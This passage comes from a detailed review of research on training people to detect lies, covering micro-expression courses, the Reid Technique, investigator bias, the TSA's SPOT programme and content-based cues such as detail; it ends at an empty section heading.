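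Hartwig and Bond (2014) tested whether combinations of cues predict lying better when speakers are highly motivated or emotional, and found no statistically significant differences. In 16 of their 144 groups, the speakers were highly motivated, and most of these speakers had lied to cover up a crime. Cues predicted lying with a correlation of 0.55 in these groups, 0.48 in groups with moderate motivation and 0.54 in groups with no special motivation. The correlation was 0.55 for lies that came with strong emotion and 0.51 for other lies.

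Hartwig and Bond suggest that high stakes affect honest people much as they affect liars. An innocent murder suspect also has good reason to be afraid, so fear does not separate the guilty from the innocent. Their result has limits, since 16 groups are not many and the studies compared also differ in other ways. They also measured only how well cues worked overall. Serious lies might be no easier to detect than trivial ones but show different signs, in which case a course based on trivial lies would teach the wrong signs for serious ones.

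Levine objects that the argument about stakes can become circular. When an experiment fails to find the expected cues, supporters explain the failure by saying the stakes were too low, and they cite the same failure as evidence that the stakes were too low. To avoid this, researchers would have to say beforehand how high the stakes must be.

Other researchers accept that cues are weak when people merely watch, and propose to strengthen them through questioning. *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (2007) starts from the idea that lying often takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because liars have to invent a story and can't assume others will believe them. In its experiments, some interviewees told their story in reverse order. This should be harder for liars, so their behaviour should differ more from that of truth-tellers and observers should find the lies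 easier to spot.

This fits well with the lens model, since it tries to make lying more predictable, and predictability is the weakest of the three terms. In their 2014 analysis, Hartwig and Bond found that lies were no more predictable in interviews than in monologues, but this does not count against the approach, because they had too few studies to separate ordinary interviews from strategic ones. Levine is more sceptical of methods that rely on mental effort. He points out that their supporters cite the 2003 review against Ekman's emotional cues but then rely on their own individual studies, which are open to the same problems of overfitting and failed replication.

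He is more hopeful about questioning that tests the content of what people say. In a randomized trial at international airports, the psychologists Ormerod and Dando had security agents train for two weeks in either suspicious behavioural signs or this kind of active questioning. Agents who looked for signs caught 3% of the mock passengers, while those who used active questioning caught about two-thirds. A full comparison also needs the share of honest passengers each group wrongly suspected. But the agents trained in signs missed 97% of the liars, so they can hardly have learned much about lying.

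### Micro-expressions

The best-known attempt to teach emotional cues focuses on micro-expressions, facial expressions that last a fraction of a second and supposedly reveal an emotion the person is trying to hide. Ekman created a computer course, the Micro-Expressions Training Tool, that shows such expressions and teaches people to name them. People can learn to do this, but that alone doesn't show that it helps them detect lies.

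In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 90 people to Ekman's course, a placebo course or no training. Each person then judged five videos. Those who had taken Ekman's course did no better than the other two groups, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. Co-author Chris Street complained in the University of Huddersfield's announcement of the results, *Study finds flaws in leading security lie detection training tool*, that US government agencies had begun using the tool without evidence that it helps people detect lies.

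The experiment was small, however. If the three groups were equal in size, each gave only 150 verdicts, and chance alone would often create differences of five or six points between them. The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of four points, which is about the average for training courses.

In a study of older adults, Stanley and Webster checked each step at which training could fail. The group trained on faces used Ekman's tool for about 75 minutes, and its recognition of micro-expressions rose from 39% to 52%. The researchers also used software to confirm that facial expressions differed between lies and truths in some of the test videos, and they scored people only on videos with valid cues. Even so, the face-trained group's accuracy at detecting lies fell from 64% to 52%. The untrained group, which spent the time on puzzles and questionnaires,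 rose from 51% to 58%. A third group, trained on verbal cues, raised its score on a recognition test from 46% to 78% but showed no significant change in lie detection.

The face-trained group's drop in accuracy probably exaggerates the harm. Although the researchers assigned people at random, this group started about ten points ahead of the others, and unusually high first scores tend to fall on a second test. Each person's score was also based on only a few videos. Still, the face-trained group finished about five points behind the untrained group, so there is no sign that the training helped. Stanley and Webster suggest that older adults may judge better from first impressions than from deliberate analysis, but practice could also explain why the untrained group improved.

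### A ten-week course for police

The most favourable result for this kind of teaching comes from much longer training. In *Positive Effects in Detecting Lies from Training to Recognize Behavioral Anomalies*, Matsumoto, Hwang and colleagues (2012) studied 56 senior officers, most of them American, at the FBI's National Academy. Over ten weeks the officers took two courses at once, one on nonverbal behaviour and one on the wording of statements, each with time for 22 two-hour classes. They practised with micro-expression software, analyzed real police statements and interviewed role players.

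The officers judged ten short videos before the courses and ten others afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 62%. They improved on both lies (48% to 63%) and truths (55% to 61%), so they had not simply become more suspicious. Calculated from these averages, d′ rose from about 0.07 to 0.60, a large improvement for this field.

But the study had no control group. Matsumoto and colleagues explain that the academy's timetable made one impossible. They think it unlikely that experienced officers would improve merely by attending a course, and they found no significant increase in the time that officers spent on the second test. These points do little to rule out other explanations, given that an untrained group improved by seven points in the study of older adults and a placebo lesson produced a six-point gain in Levine's experiments.

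Untrained students had earlier judged the same videos, averaging 56% on one set and 58% on the other. The officers began about 5 to 7 points below these students and finished only about 4 to 6 points above them. After ten weeks of classes, their advantage over the students was close to the average for much shorter courses.

The gain was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 43% to 68% on videos of people denying a theft, but went from 60% to 54% on videos of people stating opinions, a change small enough to be chance. Both groups of speakers faced the same rewards and penalties, including the threat of an hour of loud noise if the interviewer thought they were lying, so high stakes alone cannot explain why the officers improved only on the theft videos. Each test contained only five videos of each kind. Matsumoto and colleagues had matched the two tests for overall difficulty, but they report no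 separate check that the theft videos were equally difficult, and all the improvement occurred on those videos.

Two of the four authors, Matsumoto and Hwang, had a commercial interest in the subject. Both listed the company Humintell among their affiliations, and the officers trained with micro-expression tools available from its website. Humintell sells online courses and live workshops. Its page *Research on Behavioral Indicators of Deception Supplemental Material* lists Hartwig and Bond's 2014 analysis, in which strong emotion made no significant difference to how detectable lies were. The commercial interest is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the study with a control group, though it does not mean the officers' improvement wasn't real. Those researchers would also need to teach the two courses separately, because the officers learned to analyze both wording and faces,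 and their scores don't separate the effects of the two.

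## When does training make people more suspicious but no more accurate?

The largest loss of accuracy in Hauch and colleagues' review came from an experiment on the Reid Technique, an interrogation method that also produced one of the largest gains. People who took the course became less accurate, but they were more confident and more inclined to believe that a suspect was lying. Other kinds of training have also made people more suspicious.

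### What the Reid Technique teaches

John E. Reid and Associates has trained tens of thousands of law-enforcement professionals in the Reid technique, which has two stages. The investigator first interviews the suspect without making accusations, partly to judge whether the suspect is telling the truth. If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, he or she begins an interrogation, asserting the suspect's guilt and cutting off denials.

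Kassin and Gudjonsson, in a 2004 review of research on confessions, describe how the technique's manual tells investigators to make the first judgment. They should watch for verbal signs of lying, such as long pauses and answers that sound qualified or rehearsed, and for averted eyes, slouching, grooming, a frozen posture, or an anxious, unconcerned or guarded attitude. They should also ask questions that guilty and innocent people supposedly answer differently, such as whether the person who committed the crime deserves a second chance, on the assumption that innocent people will be quick to recommend harsh treatment. The manual claims that investigators trained this way can judge correctly 85% of the time, far above the 54% that people average in experiments.

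When someone at a conference asked Joseph Buckley, the company's president, whether his methods might cause innocent people to confess, he said no, "because we don't interrogate innocent people." That is true only if interviewers can reliably identify innocent people during the interview.

Two American cases show how investigators can mistake either too much or too little emotion for a sign of guilt. Investigators in Florida suspected Thomas Sawyer of sexual assault and murder because his face flushed and he seemed embarrassed. They did not know that he had a social anxiety disorder that made him blush and sweat. He confessed after 16 hours of interrogation, but a judge suppressed the confession and the charges were dropped. In California, detectives suspected 14-year-old Michael Crowe of murdering his sister, partly because they thought he showed too little emotion. He also confessed, and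 prosecutors dropped the case after her blood was found on a drifter's clothing.

A long list of signs can make people suspicious even if none of the signs is related to lying. Suppose a course teaches ten signs, and each appears in one interview in five, independently of the other signs and of whether the person is lying. About 89% of honest people will show at least one sign, and 62% will show two or more. A trainee who treats two signs as proof of a lie will therefore accuse most honest people, and will have specific reasons for each accusation.

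### An experiment with 40 students

In *I'm Innocent!*, Kassin and Fong (1999) tested how the training affects people's judgment. They had 16 people either commit one of four mock crimes (shoplifting, vandalism, breaking and entering, or breaking into a computer) or do something similar but innocent. Everyone had an incentive to deny the crime, and the researchers filmed their interrogations.

The researchers then randomly assigned 40 college students to two groups of 20. One group learned the Reid signs from the technique's manual and training videos, and the other had no training. Each student judged eight suspects, half of them guilty, knowing only that between a quarter and three-quarters were lying.

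The untrained students judged about 4.5 of the eight suspects correctly (56%), and the trained students about 3.7 (46%). Yet the trained students were more confident, rating their certainty at 6.55 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.91 for the untrained students, and they gave more reasons for their verdicts. They were also more inclined to judge suspects guilty.

This extra suspicion can't fully explain the 46% score, because half the suspects were lying and a student who accused everyone would have scored 50%. The score must also reflect chance or signs that pointed the wrong way in these recordings. The second explanation is plausible, because three of the four "valid" cues in Levine's placebo experiments also pointed the wrong way.

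Chance is also a plausible explanation for the difference between the groups. Each group gave only 160 verdicts, and the gap was about 16. If all 40 students had guessed at random, a gap that large would have appeared in about one experiment in twelve. The published difference is statistically significant only because the students' scores varied less than random guessers' scores usually do.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that the lesson failed to help than that it generally makes people less accurate. The large gain from Reid training in the study of real theft suspects is also evidence against a general loss of accuracy. Kassin acknowledges in *On the Psychology of Confessions* that the experiment was also limited because the observers were students rather than detectives and their training was a condensed version of the real course.

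John E. Reid and Associates has broader objections to laboratory research. In *The Difference Between Research and Reality*, the company argues that participants had little reason to care whether anyone believed them, that interviewers were untrained and asked few follow-up questions, and that most studies never established how each person normally behaved. In a separate position paper, it advises investigators to weigh a suspect's behaviour together with the facts of the case and the evidence.

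The objection about motivation is weak, because Hartwig and Bond found lies about equally predictable at high and low stakes. The objection about normal behaviour is more reasonable, since a student watching a short video has little to compare a suspect with. But knowing how a suspect usually behaves may not help much, given how much each speaker in Levine's recordings varied. The advice to consider the evidence is sensible, but it makes the training harder to assess. If an investigator reaches the right verdict because of a fingerprint, that isn't evidence that reading posture works. Kassin and Fong left out such evidence so that they could test the behavioural signs.

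The interview questions may be more useful than the signs of deception. In *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations*, Kassin allows that some of the questions might help investigators tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, because innocent people are more willing to cooperate. In one of his experiments, 81% of innocent participants agreed to waive their rights to silence and to a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones.

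### Whether police training has the same effect

In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) examined whether real investigators show the same suspicion. They first reanalyzed earlier research using signal detection theory and found that neither training nor experience improved discrimination between truths and lies, but both were associated with more "lie" verdicts. They called this tendency "investigator bias."

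They then showed Kassin and Fong's videos to 44 investigators, 25 from Florida and 19 from Ontario. The investigators were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, but rated their confidence at 7.05, higher than either group of students did. Those with more training or experience were more likely to judge suspects deceptive but were no more accurate.

This is limited evidence about training. The reanalysis covered only six studies, and just two of them compared trained people with untrained ones. The other four compared investigators with ordinary people, and those groups differ in many ways besides training. The students in the new comparison were the same 40 as in the 1999 experiment, so their results do not confirm the earlier finding. The investigators were also not randomly assigned to training. Officers who were already suspicious may have been keener to take courses in lie detection,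 or their departments may have been keener to send them.

*I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) found a similar pattern when investigators judged whether prison inmates' confessions were true. Of the 57 investigators, 33 had special training in detecting deception and interviewing suspects. Training had no significant correlation with accuracy (−0.13), but trained investigators believed more of the false confessions (0.27). Believing a confession means judging the speaker guilty, so the bias was towards guilt rather than disbelief. This study also relied on training the investigators already had, so it cannot show that the training caused the bias.

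In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told participants that exactly half the confessions were true. This removed the investigators' bias but did not improve their accuracy or lower their confidence.

Hauch and colleagues note that other researchers have found no investigator bias, and suggest that differences in experimental designs, tasks and participants may explain the disagreement. Training does not always make officers more suspicious. The officers in Matsumoto's ten-week course got better at judging both lies and truths, though the study had no control group. In Ormerod and Dando's airport trial, agents trained to look for suspicious signs caught only 3% of the mock passengers, so they cannot have been suspicious of many people. Most travellers are honest, and agents who screen them every day may be slower to accuse anyone than students who have been told that at least a quarter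 of the suspects are lying.

### Signs of lying and signs of truth

The direction of the bias seems to depend on what a course teaches people to look for. *Training to Detect What?* (Masip, Alonso and colleagues, 2009) compared lessons on signs of deception with lessons on signs of truthfulness. The first made people more likely to judge statements deceptive, and the second made them more likely to judge statements truthful.

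Long lists of cues would be expected to have this effect, because most statements contain both some hesitation and some convincing detail. The same statement therefore gives someone looking for hesitation a reason to disbelieve it and someone looking for detail a reason to believe it. Hauch and colleagues found the same pattern across the studies they reviewed, where courses that taught signs of truthfulness raised accuracy only on truths.

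The signs taught in training need not be valid to make people more suspicious. Levine reports that in the placebo experiments, people who learned useless signs of lying called more statements lies than untrained people did, and so did people who learned valid signs. The effect size was 0.81, which is large. If the number of "lie" verdicts follows a bell curve in each group, about 79% of the trained people called more statements lies than the average untrained person did.

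A course could teach both kinds of signs in the hope that the two biases cancel out. That would protect honest speakers from extra suspicion, but trainees would become more accurate only if the signs differed between lies and truths.

### How much of the average gain is suspicion

Most courses do better than the one Kassin and Fong tested. In the older averages that Levine cites, trained judges became somewhat better at telling lies from truths (d′ rose by about 0.10) and somewhat more suspicious (c moved by about the same amount towards "lie").

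The signal detection formulas can also estimate what would have happened if only one of these had changed. In the next table, the first and last rows use the reported averages, and the two middle rows show these estimates.

| Judges | Lies judged correctly | Truths judged correctly | Overall, if half are lies | Overall, if one in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49% | 58% | 53.5% | 57.1% |
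| With the added suspicion only | 53% | 54% | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| With the added ability only | 51% | 60% | 55.5% | 59.0% |
| Trained | 55% | 56% | 55.5% | 55.9% |

About 4 of the 6 extra points of accuracy on lies come from suspicion and only 2 from ability. A researcher who tested trainees only on lies would therefore conclude that the course improved skill three times as much as it did.

On a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, training raises overall accuracy by 2 points, entirely because people get better at telling lies from truths. The added suspicion doesn't change overall accuracy, because the extra lies people catch are offset by the extra truths they misjudge. If only one statement in ten is a lie, however, the same training lowers overall accuracy from 57.1% to 55.9%. The better ability alone would have raised it by about 2 points, but the added suspicion lowers it by more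 than that because it applies mostly to honest people.

With these averages, trained and untrained judges would both be right 55.75% of the time if a quarter of the statements were lies. Training improves overall accuracy if lies are more common than that and reduces it if they are rarer. In nearly all experiments, half the statements are lies, so a course can improve accuracy in the laboratory and still increase errors in a workplace where most people tell the truth.

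These calculations treat an average of many studies as if it described one typical judge, but the split between ability and suspicion will differ from course to course. Hauch and colleagues' newer averages are more favorable to training, though they also suggest that it adds some suspicion.

### When extra suspicion is worth having

Overall accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors are much worse than others. An organization may be willing to disbelieve honest people more often if missing a lie would be a disaster.

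With Levine's averages, training catches 6 more of every 100 lies and wrongly rejects 2 more of every 100 truths. How good a trade this is depends on how common lies are and on how the costs of the two errors compare:

| Share of statements that are lies | Extra lies caught per 1,000 statements | Extra truths rejected per 1,000 statements | Training pays if a missed lie costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
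| 50% | 30 | 10 | One-third of a false accusation |
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 3 false accusations |
| 1% | 0.6 | 19.8 | 33 false accusations |

If training added only suspicion, the trade would be worse. When one statement in ten is a lie, trainees with the added suspicion shown in the earlier table would catch 4 more lies per 1,000 statements but reject 36 more truths. To justify that, a missed lie would have to do at least nine times as much harm as a false accusation. An organization that wants this trade could tell its staff to question more people instead of paying for a course.

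By contrast, criminal law traditionally treats convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. Kassin accepts that this principle might need adjusting in extreme cases, such as questioning terrorism suspects who pose an imminent threat. But if a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed lie, training with these average effects would do more good than harm only where more than about 77% of statements were lies.

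A false accusation does little harm if the next step is likely to correct it. A bank clerk who doubts a customer's story can ask for another document, and an honest customer loses a few minutes. The next step in the Reid Technique is an interrogation by someone who already believes the suspect is guilty. Kassin argues that people who hold such a belief tend to look for information that confirms it and to interpret ambiguous answers as support for it. According to the technique's manual, a successful interrogator also needs great confidence in his ability to detect lies. If training raises confidence without raising accuracy, investigators become less likely to notice that their first impression was wrong.

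Suppose a trained judge with the average d′ of 0.28 hears a statement that seems unusually deceptive, two standard deviations above the midpoint between the average lie and the average truth. According to signal detection theory, a lie is only about 1.75 times as likely as a truth to make that impression. If 10% of statements are lies, this one has about a 16% chance of being a lie. That may justify another question or a quick check of the facts, but the speaker is still probably honest.

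Airport security seems to offer the best case for extra suspicion, because an attacker who gets through could kill hundreds of people, while a wrongly suspected traveller usually loses only some time. Between 2007 and 2013, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent about $900 million on a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). TSA officers watched passengers for more than 90 signs of stress, fear or deception, and sent those who showed enough of them for additional screening.

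Even when missing an attacker does this much harm, officers who look for signs have to do better than random checks. If officers had the average accuracy of trained judges, they would stop 55% of liars and 44% of honest passengers. Stopping 44% of passengers at random would catch 44% of the liars, so the officers' judgment would catch only 11 more of every 100 liars. Whether that justifies a specialist workforce depends on what else the money could buy.

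The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013) that the available evidence did not show that behavioural signs could identify dangerous passengers. The GAO cited reviews of more than 400 studies in which people detected deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. It also found that the share of passengers whom officers selected for extra screening differed greatly between airports, which raised doubts about whether officers were applying the signs consistently.

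The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, rejected the recommendation to limit funding. Its own 2011 study compared SPOT with random selection and found that SPOT was more likely to pick out high-risk passengers, such as people carrying fraudulent documents. This was the right comparison, but the auditors judged the result inconclusive because of problems with the study's design and data. Carrying a false document is also a poor stand-in for planning an attack, since people do it for many other reasons.

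The TSA later cut its list to 36 signs. The GAO reported in 2017 that the agency lacked valid evidence for 28 of them. By then the TSA had begun moving its specialist behaviour officers into the ordinary screening workforce.

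## Which kinds of training work better?

Lessons about what people say have improved lie detection more than lessons about how people look or sound, raising accuracy by about 7 points on a typical test, compared with 2 to 4 for other kinds of training. In newer experiments, people who judged only how detailed a statement was have often done as well or better. But nearly all the statements in those experiments were alibis, where detail is an unusually good cue.

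### Results by type of lesson

Hauch and colleagues sorted their 30 studies by what the trainees received. The table's last column converts each effect into percentage points on a test of 20 statements, again assuming that scores vary only by chance.

| Training | Studies | Average effect on accuracy (g) | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal content cues | 7 | 0.65 | 7 points |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 | 4 points |
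| Nonverbal and vocal cues | 10 | 0.28 | 3 points |
| Feedback alone | 4 | 0.19 | 2 points |

The lower figures are not far above the effect of placebo training. Five experiments that gave people useless cues or false feedback had an average effect of 0.15, or 0.03 without the one with the largest effect. Lessons on vocal cues alone also averaged 0.03.

Adding verbal cues to a list of visible and vocal ones doesn't reliably improve a course. Of the three studies that tried this, two were the Reid Technique experiments, which had opposite results, and the third had an effect of −0.36.

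The figure for content lessons is less certain than it looks. Some studies tested several lessons, and when Hauch and colleagues analyzed each type of lesson separately, the effects in ten tests of content lessons averaged 0.52 and ranged from −0.43 to 1.17. Four of the seven studies in the table came from Sporer's laboratory, but they do not explain the advantage of content lessons, because the published averages and confidence intervals imply an effect of about 0.76 for the other three.

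### What content lessons teach

Most content lessons draw on one of two lists of criteria. One is criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), which assumes that accounts of real experiences differ in quality from invented ones. It has 19 criteria that are all supposed to be more common in true statements, such as a logical structure, reported parts of conversations, and admissions that the speaker has forgotten something.

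Reality monitoring comes from research on how people distinguish their own memories of real events from memories of things they only imagined. Applied to other people's statements, it predicts that true accounts will contain more detail than false ones about what the speaker saw and heard, where people and objects were, and when things happened.

Both lists are based on the same difference between liars and honest people. An honest person can keep drawing on memory, but a liar has to invent each detail, remember it, and worry that someone will check it.

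Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, explain that CBCA is far from a reliable test, although courts in many countries admit it as evidence and meta-analyses find that its criteria do distinguish true statements from false ones. Even at the upper end of the estimates, an assessor who wanted to catch 95% of lies would also reject 75% of true statements, and one who wanted to reject only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1, which is four times that of untrained judges but gives only about 69% correct judgments when half the statements are lies.

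Brennen and Magnussen add that many accuracy figures for CBCA show how well a statistical analysis could separate true statements from false ones at best, not how well human assessors do. The best estimate is that human assessors are 12 percentage points less accurate, which would reduce the usual figure of about 70% to 58%, close to what Hauch and colleagues' results imply for people who take a content course.

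### Looking for signs of truth

Most content lessons teach signs of truthfulness, while other courses mostly teach signs of lying. Hauch and colleagues compared the two approaches in ten studies that reported accuracy for lies and truths separately. Courses on signs of truthfulness raised accuracy by 0.78 for truths and 0.25 for lies. Courses on signs of lying raised accuracy for lies by 0.55 and left accuracy for truths almost unchanged (−0.05).

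The next table applies these effects to the average untrained judge on a test of ten lies and ten truths. It assumes that scores vary only by chance.

| Judges | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61% | 48% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Taught signs of lying | 61% | 56% | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Taught signs of truth | 74% | 51% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

On these estimates, learning signs of truth makes people more trusting, but that isn't its only effect. Greater trust alone would have made them catch fewer lies than before, but they caught slightly more. This training would be especially useful where most people are honest. If one statement in ten were a lie, judges taught signs of truth would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 60% for each of the other groups.

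But only four studies taught signs of truth, and in all four the signs were verbal. Their success may come from the use of verbal signs, the focus on truth, or both. To find out, researchers could teach one group verbal signs of truth, such as rich detail, and another group verbal signs of lying, such as contradictions, and have both groups judge the same statements.

### Feedback

Telling people whether they were right improves performance at many tasks. Hauch and colleagues cite a review of 607 comparisons in which feedback had an average effect of 0.41. In lie detection the average was only 0.19. When they left out one unusually successful study, it fell to 0.06, which was indistinguishable from zero.

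Trainees may learn too little from being told only whether a speaker lied. Someone who hears that the last speaker was lying still doesn't know which of the speaker's many words and movements pointed to the lie.

Three studies combined feedback with a lesson on cues and found effects of 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50. Most of the benefit may come from the lesson. In Fiedler and Walka's study, which found the largest effect, the same kind of lesson without feedback had an effect of 1.36.

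### Judging only the amount of detail

Content methods can take a long time to learn. One that Sporer developed has 52 cues and requires three weeks of training. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* that people struggle to combine many weak and conflicting cues, so they asked participants to judge only the best cue and ignore everything else.

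Most of their early experiments used 64 written alibis from students. Half the students had stolen an exam in a mock crime and claimed to have been doing something ordinary on campus, while the others truthfully described what they had done there. In two experiments, 338 people recruited online each rated 16 alibis on a scale from −100 to +100. One group rated honesty and could use any signs they liked. Another rated only how detailed each alibi was, without knowing that the study was about lying. A third rated how easily someone could verify the alibi, for example from a card payment or a named witness.

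People who rated alibis for honesty could not tell true ones from false ones, giving true alibis an average of 27 and false ones 25. Those who rated detail gave true alibis an average of 37 and false ones 15. Rating verifiability worked about as well as rating detail. In other experiments, rating detail also worked with transcripts of German interviews, and it worked just as well when people knew they were trying to detect lies.

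To turn the ratings into verdicts, Verschuere and colleagues averaged everyone's ratings of each alibi. They then found the cut-off that best separated true from false alibis in one experiment and applied it to the other. This method correctly classified 65% to 67% of the alibis using ratings of detail, 69% to 70% using ratings of verifiability, and 50% to 52% using ratings of honesty.

These percentages measure how well a group's pooled ratings work, and one person's ratings would contain more error. The cut-off also worked for a second group of readers, but because both experiments used the same 64 alibis, this doesn't show whether it would work for new liars.

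Another experiment did use new liars. Four interviewers questioned 44 students about the previous half hour, when 21 had stolen an exam and 23 had looked for a place to study. The interviewers encouraged each student to talk for ten minutes, rated the account's detail from 0 to 10, and accepted it as true if it scored 6 or more. They were right about 91% of the honest students and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, which is exceptionally high for this field.

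The interviewers were right in 35 of 44 verdicts, so the method's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 89%. No interviewers judged the students without the rule, so the experiment cannot show how much the rule contributed. Asking people to talk at length may have made the liars easier to spot by any method.

These results may be consistent with Hartwig and Bond's finding that people already give cues roughly the right weight, because that finding is an average over many kinds of lies, most of which offer no strong cue. When one cue is much better than the rest, people may give it far too little weight, or not know whether it suggests a lie or the truth. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people about detail, and 35% said that liars give less of it while 37% said that liars give more.

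### One cue or several

Verschuere and colleagues then tested whether using one cue works better than using several. In Study 8, some people rated only a statement's detail before deciding whether it was true, while others rated its detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. Those who used one cue were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who used four. The gap was larger in Study 9, where the figures were 66.4% and 59.1%.

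The comparison put people using four cues at some disadvantage. In Study 8, one of the four cues, admissions of forgetting, was useless because it was equally common in true and false statements. Study 9 replaced it with a better cue, spontaneous corrections. But people who rated only detail now had a fixed rule, to call a statement true if they had rated it 6 or higher, while people with four cues still had to decide for themselves how to combine their ratings.

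In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated the experiments with 549 new participants and tested the single cue with and without the fixed rule. The next table compares the results.

| What people used | Study 8 | Study 9 | Zickfeld and Elbæk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail, with a fixed rule | – | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| Detail, without a fixed rule | 58.9% | – | 62.4% |
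| Four cues, without a fixed rule | 54.3% | 59.1% | 64.2% |

Without the fixed rule, people who used one cue did slightly worse than those who used four. With the rule they did better, but by only 2.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the original study. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication of Study 9, but the support is weak. The results with the rule were only 1.23 times as likely if one cue has an advantage as if it has none (a Bayes factor of 1.23). The results without the rule were about 17 times as likely if one cue has no advantage as if it has one.

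The fixed rule therefore seems to matter more than the number of cues. People who rate a statement's detail correctly can still reach the wrong verdict if they let other impressions influence them. This may have happened in an earlier study that Verschuere and colleagues describe. Its participants rated statements on 11 cues and noticed that the true ones were more detailed, but their verdicts were no better than chance. A better test of several cues would give people an equally simple rule for combining them, such as adding up the ratings.

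### When a liar looks honest

In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing a speaker makes it harder for people to focus only on detail. In their first experiment, 109 people judged the same statements either as text or on video. Those who followed the detail rule were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for those who judged freely, and seeing the speaker made no clear difference.

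Next, the researchers chose videos in which the stereotype that liars avoid eye contact would mislead people. Honest speakers looked away about 80% of the time and liars 29%. In a comparison set, both groups looked away about equally often.

| Method | Ordinary videos | Misleading eye contact |
|---|---|---|
| Detail rule, 88-person experiment | 83.5% | 59.5% |
| Free judgment, 88-person experiment | 57.1% | 56.8% |
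| Detail rule, 143-person experiment | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| Free judgment, 143-person experiment | about 58% | 39.4% |

On the misleading videos, the detail rule lost nearly all its advantage in the smaller experiment but kept a large advantage in the bigger one. A third group in the bigger experiment, who followed a rule about eye contact, were right 52% of the time on the ordinary videos and 19% on the misleading ones, so a fixed rule does not help if the cue is bad.

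Lob and colleagues conclude that misleading behaviour weakens the detail rule. But detail was also a weaker cue in the misleading videos, which could account for some or all of the lost accuracy. In those videos, the original interviewers had given true accounts an average of 6.5 out of 10 for detail and false ones 4.5, compared with 7 and 3 in the ordinary videos. Each set also contained only eight videos.

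### How far the detail rule might carry

Tests of the detail rule have used many judges but few liars. Verschuere and colleagues' last three studies and all three of Lob's took their statements from the same set of about 45 interviews. If the liars in those interviews were unusually brief, the results of all six experiments would be skewed in the same way.

The rule also suits alibis. An honest person who has just spent half an hour walking around a campus can describe it at length, while a liar has to make up something comparable. Lob and colleagues cite an effect size of 0.94 for detail in alibis, about three times the average for all kinds of lies. A perfect judge of detail would be right about 68% of the time with that effect, compared with 56% with the average one. Someone lying about an opinion or an intention has much less to describe, so the rule can hardly work better than guessing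 in those cases.

Liars could also learn to add detail. Verschuere and colleagues accept that people with more to lose would be more likely to try this, and that researchers still need to test the rule on lies that people choose to tell. The rule would also count against honest people who say little.

In most training experiments, people judge a series of statements and gradually learn what a detailed one looks like in that series, whereas an investigator with one suspect has nothing to compare the account with. Brennen and Magnussen, who raise this problem, propose looking only at each trainee's first verdict, which would show how well a method works without other statements for comparison.

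### Knowing a cue and recognizing it

The total amount of detail in an account is easy to fake and varies with how talkative people are, so some researchers prefer more specific cues. One of these is the complication, which the psychologist Vrij and his colleagues define as "an occurrence that makes a situation more difficult than necessary". If someone says they dropped their lunch, bought another and had to queue for it, the account contains three complications. Liars tend to leave complications out because they want to keep their stories simple and think complications sound suspicious. In two experiments, liars gave fewer complications than honest people even after researchers had told them about the cue.

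In *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications*, Deeb, Vrij and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could learn to use complications to judge whether someone is telling the truth. They taught 38 people what complications are, showed them examples, and had them mark complications in 12 practice transcripts with an answer key. In a final practice test, the trainees found about two-thirds of the complications. The trainees and 49 untrained people then each judged ten transcripts about memorable events, such as a trip abroad. Half of the transcripts were false.

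The trained people looked for complications more than the untrained group did, but they did not identify them accurately in these transcripts, and their verdicts were no better. Deeb and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, because with 380 verdicts in one group and 490 in the other, chance would often create a difference of three or four points. But the failure to identify complications suggests that a cue can be valid when trained researchers count it and still be useless to people who learned it from a few pages of examples.

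By comparison, rating how detailed a statement seems requires no counting or special definition, which may be why a brief instruction was enough in Verschuere's experiments but not in Deeb's.

Knowing more about valid cues doesn't seem to help much either. Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 participants whether each of 17 verbal cues was more common in lies, more common in truths, or equally common in both. On average, they got only 5.5 right. They then judged eight statements about unpleasant events, such as an accident or a loss.

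People who knew more about the cues rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.136), but their knowledge was unrelated to how credible they found the lies (0.009). When they had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", knowledge was not significantly related to accuracy on either kind of statement. The one significant correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's credibility ratings of true statements.

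Bogaard and colleagues gave no training, and people who know more may differ in other ways, so the study cannot establish the effect of training. Still, the weak relationship fits the results of the detail experiments, where people needed a simple way to decide from what they noticed whether someone was lying. It also fits the results of courses on signs of truth, which helped people much more in recognizing truths than in recognizing lies.

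### Training people to ask questions

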